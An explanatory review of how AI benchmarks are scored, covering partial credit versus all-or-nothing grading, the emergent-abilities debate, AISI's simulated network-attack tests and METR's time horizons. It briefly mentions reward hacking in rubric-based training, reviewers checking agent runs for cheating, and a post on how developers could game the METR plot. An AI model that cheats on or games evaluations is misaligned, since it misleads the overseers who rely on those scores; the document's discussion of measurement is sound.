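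Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the original and the corrected versions. The models solved 45–60% of subproblems and 9–27% of main problems before the corrections, and 84–98% and 69–92% after them. Five of the twelve show how the scores changed:

| Model | Subproblems, original | Main problems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 23.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% |
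| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 25.0% | 92.3% | 78.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 26.6% | 89.9% | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 23.4% | 89.5% | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 21.9% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On the original version, Kimi K3 ranked first of the twelve models by subproblems and Seed 2.1 Pro by main problems. On the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more subproblems than Claude Fable 5 but fewer main problems, because its failures were spread over more of them. Converted from percentages, the counts are 22 failed subproblems across 14 main problems for Opus 4.8 and 30 across 12 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol failed five subproblems, each in a different main problem. Most of these scores come from single runs, so a lead of two or three main problems is weak evidence about which model is better.

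The corrected scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Hu and colleagues gave the models expert-written background notes and, at each step, reference solutions to the earlier steps. In the main 2024 setting, models had no notes and had to build on their own earlier code, so a mistake in one step could make later steps fail.

### Rubrics and weights

Open-ended work often has no natural list of tests, so someone has to write the scoring criteria. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. The researchers wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its original authors, which took several weeks per paper. They kept dividing each requirement until an expert could check each part in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria, which a language model marks as met or not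 met.

The criteria form a tree. At the top is the replication as a whole, below it are the paper's main contributions, and each of these branches into finer requirements. Every requirement has a weight for its importance relative to the others in its branch. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,S_c}{\sum_{c} w_c} .$$

Suppose a paper has two main findings with weights 3 and 1, and a submission earns 40% on the first and 100% on the second. The submission's score is $(3\times 40\% + 1\times 100\%)/4 = 55\%$. The overall score is the average over the 20 papers, so every paper counts equally, even though the largest rubric has 2,551 entries, including the branches, and the smallest has 94.

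Some criteria cover whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues point out that matching results would be enough to establish a replication, but they included the other two kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. They released a cheaper version that checks only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full benchmark, in separate runs. Much of the code that earned credit on the code-only version may never have produced a correct result.

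Adding easy criteria raises a partial-credit score. Suppose one model meets 5 of 10 equally weighted criteria and another meets 7. Adding ten criteria that both models meet lifts their scores from 50% and 70% to 75% and 85%. Neither model has improved, but the gap between them has halved. An all-or-nothing score wouldn't change. Arranging the criteria in a weighted tree limits the effect. If the easy criteria all go into a branch that carries a quarter of the weight, they can't raise the total by more than 25 points.

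HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, adds penalties. It has 5,000 conversations and was a collaboration with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave them from −10 to +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. If criterion $j$ of conversation $i$ has $w_{ij}$ points, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer fits its description and 0 otherwise, then

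$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}} .$$

The denominator includes only positive points, so a perfect answer scores 100% and a harmful one can score below zero. Every conversation counts equally in the overall mean, regardless of how many criteria it has.

Small changes to this rule can have a large effect on the score. In the version above, evaluators average the conversations first and raise the mean to zero only if it is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging, so an answer with a negative score counts the same as one that scores zero. If two conversations score 80% and −40%, the first method gives 20% and the second gives 40%.

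*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rescores HealthBench by giving credit for each penalty that a model avoids. This adds easy points to both the numerator and the denominator. In a conversation with 10 positive points and 10 possible penalty points, an empty answer scores zero under the original rule and 50% under the new one, because it avoids every penalty. In the paper's experiment, the new rule raised absolute scores, but under both rules scores climbed during training and then levelled off.

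Some rubrics also give partial credit within a criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a partly correct point can earn half marks and an error can lose half. One answer fully met one of seven criteria, partly met three and left out three, for a score of 35.7%. It would have scored 14.3% without the half marks and zero under all-or-nothing scoring.

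### Steps and completed runs in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has published both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores for simulated cyberattacks. Its test The Last Ones is an attack on an imitation company network, divided into 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models given a budget of 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On average, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

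With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the attack's 32 steps but never finished, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It therefore led by 69% to 50% on steps and by 30% to zero on completed runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18.

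In the formula $p^k$, $p$ is the probability of completing a step once the agent has reached it. The 69% average is lower than this because it also counts as failures the later steps that an agent never tries after getting stuck. Using 69% for $p$ with 32 steps would give a chance of finishing of less than one in 100,000, but the model finished three times in ten. If the steps form a strict chain and each is equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing requires a success rate of 96.3% on each step that the agent reaches. Under these assumptions, the agent would complete an average of 18 steps, fairly close to the measured 22.

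Small gains in per-step reliability greatly increase the completion rate over a chain this long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. In the same simple model, raising per-step reliability from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second test, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

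The steps require different amounts of work. In the earlier comparison, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so weighting each step by human time would have lowered the run's score to about 43%.

In December 2026, AISI reported results from a better-defended network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that, unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted route. There is therefore no obvious list of steps to count, and the published results are for whole runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol completed none,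 and its score of zero doesn't show how close it came.

Counting completed runs doesn't distinguish the two Astra models either, since both have perfect scores, but their costs differ. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The completed runs are strong evidence that the models could finish this test alone, but the conditions were favourable. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

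### Which rule suits which use

The main objection to partial credit is that some partly finished work is worthless. Code that never runs, for example, doesn't reproduce half a paper. If the work is useless unless all of it is right, and nobody will repair it, the score should be all-or-nothing. This applies most clearly when the score will be used to decide whether a system can do such a job unsupervised.

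For other work, a partly complete answer is still useful. A health answer that covers six of seven important points may help a patient a good deal, and a person can often fill in what an agent leaves out. Partial credit suits these uses better, as long as the weights reflect how much the parts are worth or how much work it would take to supply the missing ones. It also suits developers, who need to know where a system fails and whether a change has helped. On the competition problems in APPS, for example, all four models had a strict accuracy of zero, even though they passed different shares of the tests.

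All-or-nothing scoring also needs very reliable grading. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a perfect model passes only 82% of ten-step tasks. PaperBench averages about 416 criteria per paper, so a grader that wrongly rejected 1% of correct work would pass a perfect replication less than 2% of the time. The language model that Starace and colleagues use as a grader is far less accurate than that, so partial credit was the only practical choice for rubrics of that length.

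However, averaging can hide serious failures. On HealthBench, an answer can lose 10 points for dangerous advice and earn them back with two helpful remarks worth 5 each. A better rule for such cases makes a few critical requirements compulsory and gives partial credit for the rest, much as Agents' Last Exam does with its basic checks.

When the grader already marks each part, an evaluator can calculate both the all-or-nothing score and the partial-credit score from the same runs with almost no extra work. Reporting both helps because readers can't convert one into the other without knowing how the failures cluster. It also guards against false comparisons between benchmarks. *InclusionMed* (2026) puts five health benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, but a 60 on HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, means something different from a 60 on PhysicianBench, which requires every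 checkpoint in a case to pass.

### Who divides the work

Dividing a task into parts can also change how hard it is, if the model sees the division. In SciCode, the model receives the subproblems in order, with a description of what each function should take in and return. Tian and colleagues list breaking a complex problem into simpler ones among the abilities that SciCode requires, but the scientists have already done most of that. Even the score for whole problems therefore leaves much of the planning unmeasured.

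PaperBench hides its rubric from the agent, which has to work out from the paper what it needs to reproduce. In the Zero Energy test, the models received only the final objective. An evaluator can still grade individual steps in such tests, as long as only the grader sees the list of steps.

Hu and colleagues tested a related kind of help by removing the expert background notes, which sometimes lay out a derivation that the model would otherwise have to assemble itself. GPT-5.5 fell from 95.1% to 82.6% on subproblems and from 90.6% to 65.6% on main problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 80.5% and 51.6%. Without the notes, the two models were 2 points apart on subproblems and 14 points apart on main problems. Both still had the list of subproblems, so their scores would probably have fallen further if they had needed to plan the work themselves.

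## When a sudden gain in ability comes from the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much this explains why some abilities seem to appear all at once as language models get larger.

### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted published scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, on an axis where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. The models came in families, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, whose members differ mainly in size. On the emergent tasks, scores stayed near the level of guessing across several sizes and then climbed, where one might have expected a steady rise.

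GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Two researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, developers can't tell from small models what abilities a larger one will have, including dangerous ones.

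However, the graphs have few points. The two largest models in Gopher, one of the model families tested on MMLU, differ about 43-fold in training compute, so a gradual rise between them would look like a jump. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that the curve might be smooth if enough intermediate sizes were tested, but points out that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part.

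### A smooth rise under an exact-match score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. They start from the model's loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$, then the probability of getting one token right is

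$$p(N)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

If an answer has $L$ tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the model scores $p(N)^L$. Counting wrong tokens instead gives about $L\,(1-p(N))$, which falls in proportion to the error rate. The table shows an invented family in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Each token right | Wrong tokens in a 5-token answer | 5-token answer all right | 20-token answer all right |
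|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 10 billion | 61% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.005% |
| 100 billion | 78% | 1.1 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 88% | 0.6 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 94% | 0.3 | 73% | 29% |

The two right-hand columns contain the same curve, but a model has to be 100 times as large to reach the same score with 20-token answers. So the model size at which an ability "appears" depends partly on the answer length the test designer asked for.

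A small test set makes the rise look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7% has about an even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two 2-digit numbers or add two 4-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

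That last result is the strongest of the three because it confirms a specific quantitative prediction. The smoothness of the curve is weaker evidence because the curve has only four points, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. With so few points, a bend in the curve could as easily be hidden as exaggerated.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work mostly from published scores. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This suggests that the scoring matters, but we would have to compare the 92% with the share of tasks that used those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most jumps would occur under them anyway. Some of the other 37 metrics, such as a gender bias score, probably applied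 to very few tasks.

The search for possible jumps used a score that divides the range of results by a typical change between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the hand-compiled list.

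Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose, in image models where nobody had reported any:

- They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, such as 0.003, rose abruptly.
- Models that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters. Their scores jumped when they had to get three in a row right.
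- Networks that read handwritten digits showed the same pattern when the researchers gave credit only for whole sets of up to ten digits.

These experiments show that scoring can turn smooth progress into a sudden jump in scores, but they can't show that it caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Users often need the exact answer

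Wei replied that exact match is often the right measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance is a poor guide to usefulness here because, if each digit is a token, 98 is as close to 38 as 37 is.

This is a good reason to keep reporting exact scores, but it doesn't address the claim about what causes sudden gains. A sudden rise in correct sums can matter a great deal to users even if it comes from slow improvement in getting each digit right. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but he wrote in his reply that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The arithmetic experiment offers partial evidence, since a model's accuracy on one-digit answers roughly predicted the same model's accuracy on longer ones. Developers, however, need to predict how larger models will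 score.

### Jumps that finer scores don't remove

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their original paper. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, which fits the later argument. But on one of those tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss had a large kink. Exact-match scoring can't explain the kink, because loss doesn't depend on exact matches.

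They also used measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference, to rescore three tasks that require written answers, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because although BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit, the credit isn't proportional to the number of correct tokens. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores fell sharply as the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. Standard BLEU gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because it requires matching runs of four words.

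Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss, the average loss on that text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of school maths problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

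For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. It had the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve earlier. But a model that gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75,$$

and the models did no better than this before the threshold. A model can approach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in wrong answers.

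This casts doubt on another of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, which found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. But Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three such tasks, so some of the smooth improvement may have come from the models becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues' result is good evidence of a real threshold, though the curve bends there rather than jumping.

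Experiments with small models also suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Neither result shows how common such changes are in large models.

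### Multiple-choice questions

The formula $p^L$ can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to the cut-off, which gives a model the point only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. A tiny change in the probabilities can flip the score on one question from 0 to 1. But over thousands of questions, the average would rise gradually if different questions flipped at different model sizes. A jump in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same size, which the cut-off alone doesn't explain.

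Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 40%, while that of one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%. The right option has become more likely, but the model loses the point because the wrong option now has the higher probability. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change too.

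Wei and colleagues' data fit this account. On their three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew. At a certain model size the two averages separated, and accuracy rose as the gap opened. Scoring can hide progress before that point, but the separation is a change in the models' outputs.

### Predicting scores from loss or compute

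By 2025, much of the dispute had turned into the practical question of whether developers can predict a large model's benchmark score from small models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a common two-stage method, in which researchers first predict the loss from compute and then fit a curve from loss to accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or rose in a way that is hard to extrapolate, so sudden gains are only one of several reasons a forecast can fail.

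The experimental set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options per question, so Lourie and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. They also acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Results from 2026 are mixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. But further training to follow instructions can shift scores considerably without changing the pretraining compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical pretraining loss can perform quite differently. Du and colleagues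 found the opposite, but they held the training text and the network design fixed.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric can make extrapolation easier or harder, but that extrapolation remains hard even with carefully chosen metrics. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Exact-match scoring explains some reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but removing it doesn't make benchmark scores predictable in general.

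### Small gains per step and large gains in length

Scoring by steps can also mislead in the other direction, by making rapid progress look slow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate $s$. With a constant step accuracy $p$ and independent errors, solving $p^H=s$ for the length $H$ gives

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}, \qquad H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is close to } 1.$$

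A model that gets 90% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 7 steps in a row. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete half the time, however small the error rate already is. On a 500-question test of single steps, a model at 99% gets about five answers wrong and a model at 99.9% gets one or none wrong, so the test looks as if it has nothing left to measure. METR has measured steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. That growth is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

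Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no skill. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so failures would reflect mistakes in execution.

In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would not have reached that point until about turn 69. Larger models went considerably longer without an error than smaller ones, even though their first-step scores were almost the same.

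Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. The more errors the history contained, the lower accuracy fell. The largest models tested performed well with a long, correct history, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

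This breaks the assumption of constant $p$. A run counts as complete only if it has no errors, so mistakes caused by earlier mistakes lower the average step score without shortening the error-free run. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. Over 100 steps it averages 92%, from which the formula predicts 8 clean steps, but the true figure is 69. Using first-step accuracy instead can make the prediction too high, as it did for Qwen3-32B, because it does not reflect the drop in accuracy as a run gets longer.

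Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-$p$ formula, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step therefore produces the 18-fold difference in length between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

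These were 2025 models on an artificial task, with 20 to 50 runs for each of the leading ones. The all-or-nothing score also gives no credit for noticing and repairing an error, which an agent can do in real work. The researchers read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% looked like earlier errors leading to later ones, though such judgments are subjective.

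### What the shape of a curve can show

If every answer has a known number of parts $L$, and errors are roughly independent, an evaluator can estimate accuracy per part by taking the $L$th root of the exact-match score. If that estimate rises smoothly, the scoring is enough to explain the jump. If it still rises suddenly, the cause may be a real change in the model or a change in how its errors cluster. Scores for the separate parts can help distinguish these two causes.

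One can't calculate accuracy per step from a benchmark score without knowing $L$, the number of steps in each task. Suppose the score rises from 1% to 50% between two models. If each task has five independent steps, accuracy per step rose from 40% to 87%. If each has twenty, it rose only from 79% to 97%. The same steep rise in score could therefore reflect a large or a modest improvement in the underlying skill.

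Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure the height of the jumps before the athlete clears the hurdle. For complex reasoning, the post argues, nobody may know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone or something has solved it. A smooth measure found afterwards can explain a sudden gain in ability, but developers could have anticipated the gain only if they had known what to measure.

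## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes, or would probably take, to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

In an ordinary suite, a two-minute task and a ten-hour task are worth one point each. METR instead places each task on a scale by how long it takes a person, and reports a model's result as a time horizon in minutes or hours. The horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than a person would.

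### From a timed task to a time horizon

METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that don't easily divide into independent parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, counts 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them at once. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

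METR's suite for the first part of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Of these tasks, 66 are very short software tasks, and 157 come from HCAST, a collection of work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The other five come from RE-Bench, where the agent optimises machine-learning research code. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program scores every result.

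To find a task's human time, METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is $\sqrt{1\times4}=2$ hours. For tasks with no usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

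Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR typically made eight attempts per task in early 2026 and six by August. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If $t$ is a task's human time, the model's predicted chance of success is

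$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

The numbers $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model. When $t=h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the chance is $q$ gives

$$H_q=h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad H_{0.8}=h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

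METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope is therefore about 0.6, which means tasks must be about a tenth as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to make the observed results as probable as possible. With $S_i$ for the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded, and $n_{f(i)}$ for the number of tasks in its family, it maximises

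$$\sum_i w_i\Bigl[S_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-S_i)\ln\bigl(1-p(t_i)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{f(i)}}} .$$

The weight $w_i$ is a compromise between the item average and the group average. A family of 16 tasks would count 16 times as much as a family of one if every task had equal weight, and the two families would count equally if every family had equal weight. Under METR's rule, each of the 16 tasks has a weight of 1/4, so the larger family counts four times as much. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

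METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. Each resample first draws families from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval. METR starts with whole families because a model tends to succeed or fail on related tasks together.

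A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may solve some two-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than having an even chance on each. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when it estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, the fitted curves would predict about 60%. More attempts at the same tasks therefore add much less information than more tasks would.

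### Time Horizon 1.1 and the November 2026 update

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, released early in 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had successfully completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions.

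The new suite changed the estimates for models that were themselves unchanged:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

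Most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. But estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, which made a small difference, and the two trends cover slightly different sets of models. METR concluded that the added tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

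By May 2026, the best models were solving so many of the long tasks that METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite.

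*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, more than three times the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio is approximate.

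The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon for checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well models do this kind of work.

### How much depends on a few tasks

Most of the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours. In December 2025, the LessWrong forum post *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. With so few, a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

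METR accepts that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. It mainly responds that its confidence intervals already account for this, because the bootstrap resamples task families and tasks. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. Adding tasks lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. Its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, but the jump could therefore have been partly a statistical accident.

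METR fits its curve to the whole suite, so the 14 tasks were not the only evidence. But this also means that results on very easy tasks can change a horizon of many hours. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

This happens because the logistic curve puts success on very short tasks close to 100%. When a model fails a few of these tasks, the best fit is a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried a range of other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. One of the simplest changes, giving all models the same slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

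METR also recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which may have appeared in models' training data. The 34 public tasks make up about 15% of the suite and include all five from RE-Bench. Removing them changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

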